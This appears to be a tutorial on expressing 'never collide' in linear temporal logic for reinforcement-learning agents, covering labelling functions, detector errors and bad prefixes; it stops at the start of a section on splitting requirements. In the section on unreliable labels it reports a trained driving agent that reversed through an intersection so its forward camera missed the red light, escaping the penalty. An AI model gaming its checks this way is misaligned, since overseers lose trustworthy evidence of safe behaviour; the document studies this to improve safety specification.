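# Safety properties in linear temporal logic for learning agents: "never collide", labels and bad prefixes

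## Agents, traces and linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing how a system behaves over time. Its formulas combine yes-or-no facts, such as whether a robot has hit a wall, with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Computer scientists began using it in the late 1970s to prove that programs work correctly. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, now use it to specify what an agent must and must not do. For example, "never collide" is written G ¬collision, where ¬ means "not" and G means "at this step and at every later one".

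"Never collide" is a safety property, meaning that any run of the agent that violates it has a finite prefix that already proves the violation. The formula is easy to write, but getting a learning agent to respect it requires much more, including a definition of what counts as a collision, a procedure that recognises violations, a training objective and often a mechanism that blocks dangerous actions. All of these depend on a model of the agent and an exact meaning for the formula.

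### The track robot

The example throughout is a robot on a straight track with a wall at the end. Before any crash, its state is a pair (d, v), where d is the number of free cells ahead and v is its speed, from 0 to 3 cells per step. At each step the robot picks a new speed v′ that differs from v by at most 1, then moves v′ cells. If v′ ≤ d, the new state is (d − v′, v′). If v′ > d, the robot hits the wall and enters a separate crash state, where it stays. The robot starts at (6, 0).

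The standard model for such a situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The track robot has 29 states (28 pairs and the crash state), and its actions are the choices of a new speed. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. The state has to include the speed because the number of free cells alone does not determine which speeds the robot can pick next. The example is deterministic, so every transition has probability 0 or 1. To model a slippery track, a designer would spread the probability over several next states and keep the rest of the model the same.

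A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Alechina (2023), in *Pure Past Action Masking*, defines it as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over the actions; a deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. Consider two deterministic policies for the robot. The reckless policy speeds up by one at every step until it reaches 3, and then holds that speed. The careful policy speeds up while at least five cells are free and otherwise slows down by one until the robot stands still. Each policy produces a run, the sequence of states that the robot passes through:

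- Crash run: (6,0), (5,1), (3,2), (0,3), crash, crash, …
- Braking run: (6,0), (5,1), (3,2), (2,1), (2,0), (2,0), …

The runs diverge at (3,2), where the reckless policy picks speed 3 and the careful one picks speed 1. At (0,3) the robot has no free cell left and can only pick speed 2 or 3, so it crashes either way.

### From runs to traces

A run records the full state at every step, but most of that information is irrelevant to the requirement, so we use labels to describe the relevant facts. A label, or "atomic proposition", is a named yes-or-no fact about one time step. A labelling function L assigns to each state the set of labels true in it. The track robot's requirement uses only the label collision, which is true only in the crash state. We will also use a second label, fast, which is true when the speed is 3, to illustrate the logic.

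*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) includes the labels and the labelling function in the definition of the MDP, alongside the states and actions. *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the function as a set of event detectors that trigger when the corresponding fact is present. *Do It for HER* (2026) points out that building these detectors is a separate job from writing the formula. We assume for now that the detectors work.

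Applying L to each state of a run yields a trace, an infinite sequence of label sets. With ∅ for the empty set, the two traces are:

- Crash run: ∅, ∅, ∅, {fast}, {collision}, {collision}, …
- Braking run: ∅, ∅, ∅, ∅, ∅, ∅, …

A trace holds less information than a run. A robot that never leaves (6,0) produces the same trace as the braking run, so no formula over these two labels can distinguish careful driving from standing still. A designer who needs that distinction has to add a label for it.

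Traces are infinite by convention, even if a robot crashes and does nothing relevant afterwards. Lamport (1980), in *"Sometime" is Sometimes "Not Never"*, treated a program that halts at time n as staying in its last state at all later times. The same definitions then cover both terminating and non-terminating executions.

In this setting, a requirement is the set of acceptable infinite traces. Katoen (2019) remarks in *Model Checking* that writing out such a set explicitly is often inconvenient. An LTL formula describes the set in a few symbols.

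### What the formulas mean

The constant true and every label are formulas. If φ and ψ are formulas, then so are ¬φ, φ ∧ ψ, φ → ψ, X φ, F φ, G φ, φ U ψ and φ W ψ. Formulas can therefore nest, as in G (fast → X collision). Some papers write □ for G and ◇ for F.

Let A₀, A₁, A₂, … be a trace of label sets. The clauses below define when a formula holds at position i of the trace. The trace satisfies the formula if the formula holds at position 0. The last column gives an example on the crash run, where positions 0 to 3 are the four moving states and the crash begins at position 4.

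| Formula | Holds at position i exactly when | Reading | On the crash run |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (a label) | a ∈ Aᵢ | a is true now | fast: at 3 only |
| ¬φ | φ does not hold at i | not φ | ¬collision: at 0 to 3 |
| φ ∧ ψ | φ holds at i and ψ holds at i | both φ and ψ | ¬collision ∧ fast: at 3 only |
| φ → ψ | φ does not hold at i, or ψ holds at i | if φ now, then ψ now | fast → collision: everywhere except 3 |
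| X φ | φ holds at i + 1 | φ at the next step | X fast: at 2 only |
| F φ | φ holds at some j ≥ i | φ now or at some later step | F fast: at 0 to 3 |
| G φ | φ holds at every j ≥ i | φ now and at every later step | G collision: from 4 on |
| φ U ψ | ψ holds at some j ≥ i, and φ holds at every k with i ≤ k < j | ψ does come, and φ holds until then | ¬collision U fast: at 0 to 3 |
| φ W ψ | φ U ψ holds at i, or G φ holds at i | φ holds until ψ, or for ever if ψ never comes | ¬collision W fast: at 0 to 3 |

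The arrow applies to a single moment, so the formula fast → collision fails at position 3, where the robot is fast but has not yet crashed. To express that the crash follows one step later, we write fast → X collision. G (fast → X collision) is true of every run from (6,0), because the robot must cover at least 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 cells to reach speed 3, and then it has none left.

U and W differ on the braking run, where the robot never reaches speed 3. On that run, ¬collision U fast is false because U requires fast to hold eventually, while ¬collision W fast is true. A designer needs W to specify "no entry until the light is green" without requiring that the light ever turn green.

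Several of these operators are abbreviations that can be defined using labels, ¬, ∧, X and U. *PlatoLTL* (2026), for instance, defines F φ as true U φ and G φ as ¬F ¬φ. The second definition agrees with the clause for G φ in the table. F ¬φ holds at i when φ fails at some position j ≥ i, so ¬F ¬φ holds at i when φ holds at every position j ≥ i. For the robot, "always no collision" and "not eventually a collision" are therefore the same requirement.

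The equivalence of "eventually" and "not never" depends on reading formulas along one run at a time. Lamport's 1980 paper contrasts this linear view of time with a branching view, in which "eventually" means "at some time in every possible future". The robot at (3,2) can still brake, so on the branching view "it eventually collides" is false. It can also still accelerate into the wall, so "it never collides" is false too, which makes "not never" true where "eventually" is false. In linear time only one future actually occurs, and Lamport proves that the two are equivalent.

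### "Never collide" on two runs

With the clauses in hand, G ¬collision can be worked out position by position.

| Position | Braking run | ¬collision | G ¬collision | Crash run | ¬collision | G ¬collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (6,0) | true | true | (6,0) | true | false |
| 1 | (5,1) | true | true | (5,1) | true | false |
| 2 | (3,2) | true | true | (3,2) | true | false |
| 3 | (2,1) | true | true | (0,3) | true | false |
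| 4 | (2,0) | true | true | crash | false | false |
| 5 and later | (2,0) | true | true | crash | false | false |

Each entry in a ¬collision column depends only on the label set at that position. Each entry in a G ¬collision column also depends on all later positions. These columns are easiest to fill from the bottom up, because G φ holds at a position exactly when φ holds there and G φ holds at the next position. On the crash run, G ¬collision fails at position 4, so it fails at 3, and so on back to 0. A run satisfies the requirement if G ¬collision holds at position 0, so the braking run satisfies it and the crash run does not. The two runs have the same states and labels at the first three positions, but G ¬collision holds at those positions on the braking run and fails at them on the crash run.

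An observer reading the crash run's trace step by step can detect the violation at position 4, after five label sets, and no later step can undo it. Those five label sets are a bad prefix. In the braking run, the observer can never confirm from the trace so far that the robot will not collide, because any number of collision-free steps is consistent with a later collision. The observer can rule one out only by knowing the policy, which keeps the robot at (2,0).

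The table also shows why temporal formulas can mislead experienced people. At position 0 of the crash run, ¬collision is true and G ¬collision is false, so the implication ¬collision → G ¬collision fails. But a standard rule of temporal logic allows one to infer G P from P once P has been proved for all times. In ordinary mathematics, deriving Q from P proves "P implies Q". The same reasoning here would give P → G P, which fails in the crash run when P is ¬collision. In *Temporal Logic*, Lamport (2010) reports that he and his colleague Martín Abadi once believed a false result for several days because of the logic.

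### Origins in program verification

Safety properties and linear temporal logic both came out of work on programs that run several processes at once. Such programs can execute in too many different orders for testing to cover, so Leslie Lamport, then at Massachusetts Computer Associates, wanted proofs instead. Robert Floyd had shown in 1967 how to prove that an ordinary program never stops with a wrong answer and that it does stop. Lamport (2024) recalls in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* that few multiprocess algorithms are supposed to stop, so he had to generalise both notions.

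Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, called a property a safety property if it states that something will not happen, and a liveness property if it states that something must happen. In one of his examples, a producer process puts messages into a buffer and a consumer process takes them out. It is a safety property that the producer never puts a message into a full buffer, and a liveness property that the two never stop sending and receiving. The usual wording of the distinction, "bad things don't happen" and "good things do happen", is close to that of Lamport's 1980 paper, not the 1977 one. The 1980 paper also writes safety as □ GOOD, where GOOD stands for "the system is in an acceptable state". Replacing GOOD with ¬collision gives the robot's formula.

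Pnueli introduced the logic in *The Temporal Logic of Programs* in 1977, the year the distinction appeared. He had in mind programs such as operating systems, which run without end and so have no final output to check. He avoided describing their behaviour with explicit variables for time because he suspected that these were too powerful and would obscure which facts about time a proof needs. Instead, he adapted a fragment of tense logic, an existing field of logic concerned with past and future, and kept only the operators F and G. According to Lamport's *The Temporal Logic of Actions* (1991), X ("next") and U ("until") came with the more expressive logics that followed.

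Pnueli's model of a system was already fairly close to an MDP. It has a set of states, an initial state and a relation that specifies which states can follow each state; an MDP adds actions and probabilities. He noted that the model covers programs that manipulate physical objects, such as programs that drive robots, provided that the system evolves in discrete steps. Lamport expected temporal logic to be another useless formalism when he went to a Stanford seminar on it in 1977–78, but he later counted attending among the best decisions he ever made.

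### Why people who train agents took it up

Reinforcement learning normally describes an agent's aim with a reward, a number the agent receives after each step. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Everything the designer cares about goes into this one sum, so a large enough gain on one item can offset a loss on another.

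Suppose the track robot earns one point per cell covered and loses c points when it crashes. The crash run is worth 1 + 2γ + 3γ² − cγ³, and the braking run 1 + 2γ + γ². The crash run scores higher whenever c is below 2/γ, or about 2.2 points if γ is 0.9. A bigger penalty reverses the order, but the designer has to work out how big it must be. If outcomes are partly random, a policy that crashes occasionally may still score higher on average if it earns enough on its other runs.

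A formula instead divides runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and no amount of distance covered makes the crash run acceptable. Satisfaction is a matter of degree only for a policy, not for a single run. *PlatoLTL* defines the satisfaction probability of a policy as the probability that its run satisfies the formula, and *SpecRLBench* (2026) calls a policy optimal if it maximizes this probability. The careful policy scores 1 for G ¬collision and the reckless policy scores 0. Many researchers keep a reward as well. Alechina's lecture uses a definition of safe reinforcement learning in which the agent learns an optimal policy while satisfying a temporal-logic safety specification, both during learning and afterwards. The reward then ranks policies within the limit set by the formula.

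Good average performance does not guarantee that an agent never collides. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 agents on each of two navigation tasks and wrote the safety requirement as "always not COLLIDE". They then examined the five best agents for each task, which succeeded about 95% of the time and had no collisions in 100 random trials. Formal verification, which checks a neural network against every possible input rather than a sample, found inputs for each agent on which it could hit a wall. This result does not show how often such inputs arise in practice, and some may be very rare. It does show that a policy can avoid collisions in every trial without satisfying "never", and the formula gives the verifier an exact property to check.

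Another reason to state objectives in logic, according to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), is that it is concise and intuitive to humans. This seems right for a single formula like G ¬collision, but Lamport's experience suggests that long lists of formulas are hard to understand. He watched two colleagues spend days trying to specify a simple first-in, first-out queue in temporal logic, and concluded that people cannot understand the consequences of many separate properties taken together. He also cites the published memory specification of the Alpha processor, a list of properties that turned out to allow an arbitrary value to be written to memory and then justified by a later read. Lamport attributes the problem to specifying systems with lists of properties, so a different notation would not remove it.

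## How a collision becomes a label

The formula G ¬collision constrains the collision label rather than the physical event. If a robot hits a wall and the labelling function leaves collision out of the label set, the trace still satisfies the formula, while a harmless run violates it if the function adds collision by mistake. Formal proofs about neural networks have the same weakness. In the approach Corsi and colleagues used, a domain expert has to restate "no collision" as a relation between the network's inputs and outputs, for instance that the network must not output a left turn when the sensors show an obstacle on the left. The proof covers real collisions only as far as that relation matches them.

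### Contact, distance or force

Labels for physical systems usually depend on whether a measurement is above or below a threshold. In *Shielded Deep Reinforcement Learning for Complex Spacecraft Tasking* (Reed, Schaub and Lahijanian, 2024), each label is true exactly when the state lies in a particular region of the state space. One label is true when the satellite's stored charge is below 20%, and another when its reaction wheels (the flywheels that turn it) spin above 80% of their maximum speed. The safety formula requires that neither label is ever true.

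The satellite's requirement is itself a threshold. For a collision, the designer has to choose a measurement to represent the event, and the usual choices give conflicting results in ordinary situations. The thresholds below are only examples.

| Situation | Any contact | Distance under 10 cm | Force above 50 N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot drives into a wall at full speed | collision | collision | collision |
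| Robot brushes a curtain | collision | collision | no label |
| Robot tips over a light glass vase | collision | collision | no label |
| Robot parks 5 cm from a wall | no label | collision | no label |

Under the contact rule, a cleaning robot that finds its way by bumping into furniture would violate "never collide" during normal operation. A force threshold suits it better, as long as there are no fragile objects in its way. For a car near pedestrians, a distance threshold makes more sense because a label that appears only on contact comes too late.

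A threshold also affects where errors occur. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, trained a simulated robot car to touch pillars of a given colour, where "touch" meant coming within a set distance. Their estimates were least certain when the car stayed near that distance, and the trained car could avoid this uncertainty by driving closer. With a collision label, an agent can avoid it by keeping well away from obstacles.

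### A labelling function in code

MASA-Safe-RL is an open-source Python library for safe reinforcement learning. Its developers describe it as being at a very early stage, but it is in current use: Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a conference tutorial, run their examples on it. According to MASA-Safe-RL's *Labelling Function* page, a labelling function takes an observation and returns a collection of names, which the library treats as a set. For the track robot it could look like this:

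```python
def label_fn(obs):
    labels = set()
    if obs["crashed"]:
        labels.add("collision")
    elif obs["speed"] == 3:
        labels.add("fast")
    return labels
```

MASA-Safe-RL's *Source code for masa.common.labelled_env* shows a wrapper that runs this function once after every reset and step. It stores the result under `info["labels"]` and leaves the observation and reward unchanged. Other parts of the library then turn the label sets into a cost or, as MASA-Safe-RL's *Linear Temporal Logic (LTL)* page explains, pass them to an automaton.

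The function reads the observation, not the simulator's internal state. This keeps the labels realistic, since a deployed robot has only its sensors, but an impact that no sensor registers cannot produce a label. The names are plain strings and must match those in the formula exactly. If the function writes "Collision" and the formula uses "collision", the formula holds on every run, including the crash run. The documentation lists inconsistent vocabulary as a common pitfall.

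An empty set is the normal output for an uneventful step, so a disconnected bumper can produce the same trace as an uneventful drive. MASA-Safe-RL's *Source code for masa.common.constraints.base* also treats a missing labels entry as an empty set. The entry should rarely be missing, because the code expects a labelled environment underneath, but when it is, G ¬collision counts the step as safe.

### Transitions, persistence and the last step

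The track robot's label can depend on the state alone because the model has a separate crash state. If the simulator instead stopped the robot at the wall and put it in (0,0), a robot that braked gently in the last free cell would end up in the same state, and no function of the state could distinguish the crash from the gentle stop. Li and colleagues avoid this by defining labels on the whole transition (s, a, s′), as do Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*. Going from (0,3) to (0,0) then counts as a collision, while going from (0,1) to (0,0) does not. Another solution is to add a "has crashed" flag to the state, which is in effect what the crash state does.

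The crash state also keeps the label collision for ever. This doesn't affect whether a run satisfies G ¬collision, but it does affect the run's total cost. An example on MASA-Safe-RL's *Cost Function* page assigns a cost of 10 to each step labelled collision. If a robot lies against the wall for five steps, the total is 50 if the label persists and 10 if it marks only the impact.

Many simulators end the episode on impact, so only the final observation shows the collision. MASA-Safe-RL labels the observation that each step returns, including the final one, so the crash run gives ∅, ∅, ∅, {fast}, {collision}. A training loop that resets the simulator before reading the labels would record only ∅, ∅, ∅, {fast}, which contains no violation.

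Episodes can also end because time runs out. MASA-Safe-RL's *Labels, Costs, and Infos* tutorial distinguishes "terminated" episodes, where the task itself has ended, from "truncated" ones, which an outside limit has cut short. The distinction matters because, by convention, a halted program stays in its last state forever. If a time limit stops the track robot at (0,3), repeating the last label set gives a trace that satisfies G ¬collision, although the robot was one step from an unavoidable crash. The truncated run shows only that no collision had happened by the time it stopped.

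### Collisions between checks

A function that runs once per step records nothing about what happens between steps. A vehicle travelling at 15 m/s and checked ten times a second moves 1.5 m between checks. If the simulator treats the vehicle as a point and an obstacle 0.5 m long lies in its path, the vehicle can be in front of the obstacle at one check and past it at the next. If the checks are randomly aligned with the obstacle, the probability that one falls inside it is 0.5/1.5, or one third, so the function misses two out of three crossings on average.

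A longer vehicle makes a collision easier to detect because it overlaps the obstacle for more of its travel. A drone 0.4 m long overlaps the obstacle for 0.9 m, which raises the chance of detection to 60%, and a 4 m car overlaps it for 4.5 m, so at least one check always detects the collision. The problem mainly affects small fast vehicles, simulators that shrink vehicles to points, and obstacles that give way, such as traffic cones. A solid wall would stop the vehicle, so the next check would detect the collision.

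The track robot avoids the problem because its crash rule, v′ > d, tests the whole path. If the rule tested only the landing cell, the reckless policy, which lands on cells 1, 3 and 6, would jump over an obstacle in cell 2 without producing a collision label.

Checking 30 times a second would solve the problem in the vehicle example, because the vehicle would move only 0.5 m between checks. Where checking faster is impractical, the designer can test the swept volume, which is all the space the vehicle passes through between two checks. For a straight path and a stationary obstacle, this test catches every crossing and raises no false alarms. It needs two consecutive positions, so the designer must either label the transition or include the previous position in the observation.

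Moving obstacles make the swept test less exact. If a pedestrian steps into the 1.5 m strip just behind the vehicle within the same tenth of a second, a test that ignores timing reports a collision, even though the two used the same space at different moments. Curved paths cause similar errors when the designer encloses them in a larger, simpler shape to save computation.

A safety margin is simpler and needs only the current position. The designer enlarges the obstacle by m metres on every side, so that a point vehicle travels 0.5 + 2m metres inside it. To guarantee a check inside, this length must be at least the 1.5 metres the vehicle travels between checks, so m must be at least 0.5. In general, for speed v, time Δt between checks and obstacle length w, the margin must be at least (vΔt − w)/2. At 30 m/s, the minimum is 1.25 metres.

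Enlarging the obstacle causes many false alarms. If the obstacle is 0.5 m wide and the margin adds 0.5 m on each side, the enlarged version is 1.5 m wide, and only the middle third is real contact. For vehicles spread evenly across that width, two alarms in three are false. A vehicle that stops safely 0.4 m short of the obstacle also violates "never collide". Extending the margin only along the direction of travel removes the sideways false alarms, but the vehicle that stops short still triggers one. A designer can reduce the problem by using two labels, collision for contact and near_obstacle for the margin, and writing separate requirements for them.

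### Detector errors over an episode

Even with perfect timing, a detector makes mistakes. Its sensitivity is the probability that it reports an event that is present, and its specificity is the probability that it reports nothing when the event is absent. If the event is rare, many of the reports can be false even when both values are high. Parac and colleagues give an example in which 2 of the 108 cells in a grid contain a coffee machine and the sensor has 99% sensitivity and specificity. When the sensor fires, the probability that a machine is there is only about 65%. Most agents collide far less often than that, so a larger share of reports would be false for a collision detector with the same sensitivity and specificity.

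The operator G adds to the problem, because a single false detection at any step violates the formula for the whole run. Let α be the probability of a false detection at one step and β the probability of a miss. If errors are independent, then over n steps:

- a collision-free run gets a false violation with probability 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ;
- the detector misses a collision that stays visible for k checks with probability βᵏ.

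If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds at ten checks a second, a false detection rate of α = 1% per step means that practically every safe episode shows a violation. With α = 0.1%, 63% of safe episodes do. To reduce this to 1%, the designer needs α = 0.001%, or one false detection in 100,000 steps.

Now suppose that 100 out of 10,000 episodes contain a real collision, each visible for one check, with α = 0.1% and β = 1%. The detector catches about 99 of the collisions but also flags about 6,260 of the 9,900 safe episodes. Fewer than 2% of the flagged episodes contain a collision, so an agent trained on these labels would receive most of its penalties for safe episodes.

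Requiring three detections in a row cuts false violations to about one in a million episodes, but the function then misses every collision in this example, because each is visible for only one or two checks. A persistent label would help, since a robot that stays against the wall can be detected at many checks.

These figures assume independent errors, and Li and colleagues show how badly that assumption can fail. In one of their tasks, a robot digs for gold in a cell that it believes has a 30% chance of containing any. If the robot treats every dig as independent evidence, its belief that it has found gold rises to 51% after two digs and to 1 − 0.7ᵏ after k. But the cell either contains gold or does not, so the probability stays at 30%. Similarly, a camera that misses a glass door at one check will probably miss it at the next ten, and βᵏ is then far too low.

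### Learning with unreliable labels

According to *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025), much of the existing work assumes that the agent can observe the labels, either perfectly or with some noise. Li and colleagues tested what happens when it has to estimate them. They used reward machines, which are finite automata that read labels and pay out rewards, so that a reward can depend on what happened earlier. True labels determined the rewards during training, but the agent never saw them when it chose its actions. The study compared three ways of tracking the automaton's state:

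- *Naive*: treat the estimator's best guess about each label as fact.
- *Independent updating*: keep a probability for each automaton state and update it as if errors at different steps were unrelated.
- *History-based*: train a network to estimate the automaton's state directly from everything observed so far.

In each of three larger domains, the researchers trained the estimators on 2,000 episodes with true labels, generated by a random policy. These episodes contained 103,000 interactions in the smallest domain and 3.7 million in the largest. The researchers then trained agents with each method, averaged the results over eight runs and compared them with those of an agent that had access to the true labels.

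The clearest safety failure came in a driving task. The agent had to fetch a package and return home past a traffic light, and running a red light brought a delayed penalty. Its only camera faced forwards. The naive agent often drove through the intersection in reverse, with the light out of view. The chance of red was usually below one half, so the estimator predicted that no violation had occurred. The researchers kept training the estimator on the agent's own driving, so a lack of data does not explain the result. Agents using the other two methods waited for green.

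Independent updating failed in a different task, cleaning a kitchen. Each chore had a one-in-three chance of being done already, and the agent treated every step it spent outside the kitchen as a new one-in-three chance that the chore was done. After ten steps it would be over 98% sure that a given chore was done, and it never went in. The history-based method performed well in every domain, close to the agent with true labels. But it needs training examples of the automaton's transitions, and Li and colleagues warn that some transitions may be too rare to learn, probably including those triggered by collisions.

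Parac and colleagues learn the automaton itself from noisy labels. With sensors at 80% confidence, their agents learned to visit up to three places in order. Performance began to fall at four places and collapsed at five, because the chance of recording a run without error shrinks exponentially with the run's length. In another test, where every relevant sensor was noisy, a correct hand-written automaton did worse than the learned one. False detections accumulated over the episode and could end it too early, as in the calculation for G ¬collision.

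They also replaced the artificial noise with trained classifiers. The classifier for the event that makes the task fail was the weakest of the eight. Its average F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections, where 1 is perfect) was 0.59, compared with 0.94 for the coffee machine classifier. All of these experiments assume that the agent knows for certain whether an episode ended in success or failure. For "never collide", this means that someone or something reliable has to detect the crash.

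*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* proposes to learn the automaton from raw observations, without predefined labels. The designer would not have to build detectors, but would also no longer define what counts as a collision. Someone would then have to find out which learned symbol, if any, corresponds to a collision.

### Cost signals in a common benchmark

Safety Gym and its successor Safety-Gymnasium are widely used benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning. Safety-Gymnasium returns a cost at every step, separate from the reward. Safety Gym's total cost is 1 if any component cost is positive, according to the documentation of ALF, a library that can run the benchmark. A designer therefore cannot tell from the total whether the agent hit something or broke a different rule, or how many things it hit. If the components include other rules, "the cost is always zero" is a stronger requirement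 than "never collide". A designer who wants a collision label has to read the components separately.

A zero also means different things in different tasks. Safety Gym's easiest level has no constraints, so a perfect record there is no evidence of safety. Safety-Gymnasium includes velocity tasks, in which the cost depends on speed, not contact. MASA-Safe-RL's example cost function assigns a cost of 10 to collision and 0.1 to near_obstacle. The library's probabilistic components treat a cost above 0.5 as a violation, so they would treat the collision as a violation but not the near miss.

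### Harms without a label

If a harm has no label, every formula permits it. In MASA-Safe-RL's *Create a New Environment* tutorial, an agent makes a delivery on a grid of four cells. It can go through an empty lane or through a spill, and both routes earn the same reward. The label `spill` gives the second route a cost of 1 and marks the constraint as violated. If the programmer deletes the two lines that add this label, both routes produce the trace {start}, ∅, {goal}, and both satisfy the constraint.

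A formula could then exclude the spill only by also excluding the safe route. The same applies to a language-model agent whose labels come from its tool calls. It is also hard to list every harm in advance. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri point out in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* that a cost function for all unsafe driving would have to cover aggressive lane changes and risky overtakes, and account for every other road user in the scene.

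One reply is to make labels conservative, for example by counting any unexplained jolt as a collision. This catches some unforeseen harms, provided they resemble the ones the designer foresaw. It would catch a collision with an unfamiliar object but not a leaking battery.

Another reply is to add more labels, but each one needs a detector with its own errors, so using many labels is practical only if the detectors are very accurate. Twenty detectors that each raise one false alarm in 100,000 steps would together flag about 18% of safe 1,000-step episodes if their errors were independent.

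Auditors can also check the labelling function by comparing its output with independent evidence such as video, repair records or staged crashes. Staged crashes measure the miss rate directly. If a detector catches all of 300 independent staged crashes, its miss rate is below 1% with about 95% confidence, at least for crashes like those in the test. Finding harms that nobody has named requires people to examine whole runs without looking at the labels first. They should include runs that satisfied every formula, since an unlabelled harm leaves no violation to investigate.

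## What a bad prefix is and which requirements have one

Once the labels are fixed, a requirement is a set of infinite traces, but an observer of the agent has seen only finitely many label sets at any moment. A bad prefix is a finite sequence of label sets that violates the requirement however it continues. Some requirements have a bad prefix for every violating trace, and others have none.

### The definitions

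Let Σ be the collection of all possible label sets. With the labels collision and fast, Σ has four members: ∅, {fast}, {collision} and {collision, fast}. A property P is a set of infinite traces built from Σ. If x is a finite trace and y an infinite one, x·y is the trace that begins with x and continues with y. Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, give these definitions:

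- x is a bad prefix for P if x·y lies outside P for every infinite trace y.
- A bad prefix is minimal if none of its own shorter prefixes is bad.
- P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a bad prefix.

If x is bad, every finite extension x·z is also bad, so a violation is permanent once established. For any infinite trace y, (x·z)·y is the same trace as x·(z·y), which lies outside P because x is bad.

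The proof that G ¬collision is a safety property takes three steps.

1. A finite trace that contains collision is bad. Every continuation leaves the label where it is, so ¬collision fails at that position and G ¬collision fails at position 0.
2. A finite trace without collision is not bad. Adding ∅ for ever gives a trace that satisfies the formula.
3. A trace that violates the formula contains collision at some first position i. By step 1, its first i + 1 label sets form a bad prefix.

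Steps 1 and 2 show that the bad prefixes of G ¬collision are exactly the finite traces that contain collision. The minimal ones end at the first collision. The crash run has infinitely many bad prefixes, but only one is minimal: ∅, ∅, ∅, {fast}, {collision}.

A contradictory requirement such as G (fast ∧ ¬fast) is also a safety property. No trace satisfies it, so even the empty trace is a bad prefix.

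*RECREG* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, adds the condition that a finite automaton can recognise the bad prefixes, and calls safety properties that meet it regular. Every safety property that LTL can express is regular. "Never put down more parcels than you have picked up" is a safety property but not a regular one, because a checker would need to count without limit. *RECREG* calls the probability that a policy satisfies a regular safety property the policy's safety probability. This equals the probability that the trace has no bad prefix.

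### Unavoidable crashes

At (0,3) the track robot is certain to crash at the next step. Its trace so far, ∅, ∅, ∅, {fast}, is not a bad prefix, because continuing it with ∅ forever would satisfy G ¬collision. The robot cannot produce that continuation, but the definition covers every sequence of label sets, including those that the track makes impossible. The trace becomes a bad prefix only when the crash happens, so a program that waits for a bad prefix detects the crash too late to prevent it.

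Ignoring the environment is useful because the set of bad prefixes then depends only on the formula. The set stays the same if someone lengthens the track, fits better brakes or discovers that the model was wrong.

*On Relative and Probabilistic Finite Counterability* (2015), by Orna Kupferman and Gal Vardi, gives a definition that takes the environment into account. A prefix is bad relative to a system if all its extensions in that system violate the property. By this definition, ∅, ∅, ∅, {fast} is bad for the track robot, because only one run from (6,0) produces it, and that run is at (0,3) when the prefix ends.

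Even the relative definition misses some unavoidable crashes when applied to labels alone. Suppose the robot picks speeds 1, 1, 2 and 2. It reaches (0,2), where it must pick at least speed 1 and therefore crashes. Its trace up to (0,2) is five empty sets, the same as the trace of the braking run when the robot has come to rest at (2,0). An observer who knows the track perfectly but sees only the labels cannot tell the two runs apart at that point. To detect the danger, a program has to look at the state and work out which states are losing, as shields do.

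Randomness can also make a state losing when the record that leads there is not bad, even relative to the system. Suppose the track is icy, and from some state every choice of speed carries a 10% risk of a crash and a 90% chance of coming to rest for good. The state is losing, since no choice rules out a crash, but most continuations of the record are safe, so the record is not bad.

Kupferman and Gal Vardi also define a probabilistic version, in which a prefix is bad if almost all its extensions violate the property. Whether a prefix is bad then depends heavily on where the probabilities come from. If each of the four label sets is equally likely at every step, a collision eventually occurs with probability 1, so even the empty trace is bad for G ¬collision. But a careful robot does not produce labels at random, as this example assumes. Kupferman and Gal Vardi also combine the probabilistic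 version with a system that limits which continuations count, which makes more sense for an agent.

### Liveness and good prefixes

A liveness property is one that no finite trace can rule out. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) define P as a liveness property if every finite trace x has some continuation y such that x·y is in P. They argue that no looser definition would fit the intuition, because a finite trace with no such continuation would itself be a "bad thing", and the property would partly be about safety.

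F fast is a liveness property, because any finite trace can be extended to satisfy it by appending {fast}. Here too, the definition does not depend on the environment. A robot at rest at (2,0) has too little track left to reach speed 3, so it can no longer satisfy F fast, but its trace is not a bad prefix.

The "good thing" in a liveness property need not happen at any one moment. For example, G F charged requires the battery to be full infinitely often. The continuation that satisfies the property may also depend on what came before, as in the requirement "if the light is green at the start, the robot eventually keeps moving forever; otherwise it eventually stands still forever". Every finite trace has a continuation that satisfies this requirement, but no single continuation works for all of them. Alpern and Schneider use a requirement of this form to reject a stricter definition of liveness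 that would demand such a single continuation.

A good prefix, the counterpart of a bad prefix, is a finite trace x such that x·y is in P for every y. P is a co-safety property if every trace in P has a good prefix. The good prefixes of F fast are the finite traces that contain fast, so F fast is a co-safety property as well as a liveness property. G F charged is a liveness property but not a co-safety property, because after any finite trace the battery might never be full again.

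Negating a formula turns its bad prefixes into good ones and vice versa. For example, the bad prefixes of G ¬collision are the good prefixes of F collision. "Never collide" has no good prefixes, so no finite number of collision-free steps can confirm it.

The terms vary between authors. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, call co-safety properties "guarantee properties" and note that some work uses the definition of co-safety for liveness. Under that definition, G F charged would not count as liveness.

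### Splitting a requirement in two

Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. Suppose a robot has made an emergency stop and must stay still until an operator resets it. This requirement, written `stopped U reset`, fails with a bad prefix if the robot moves before the reset, and without one if the reset never comes.

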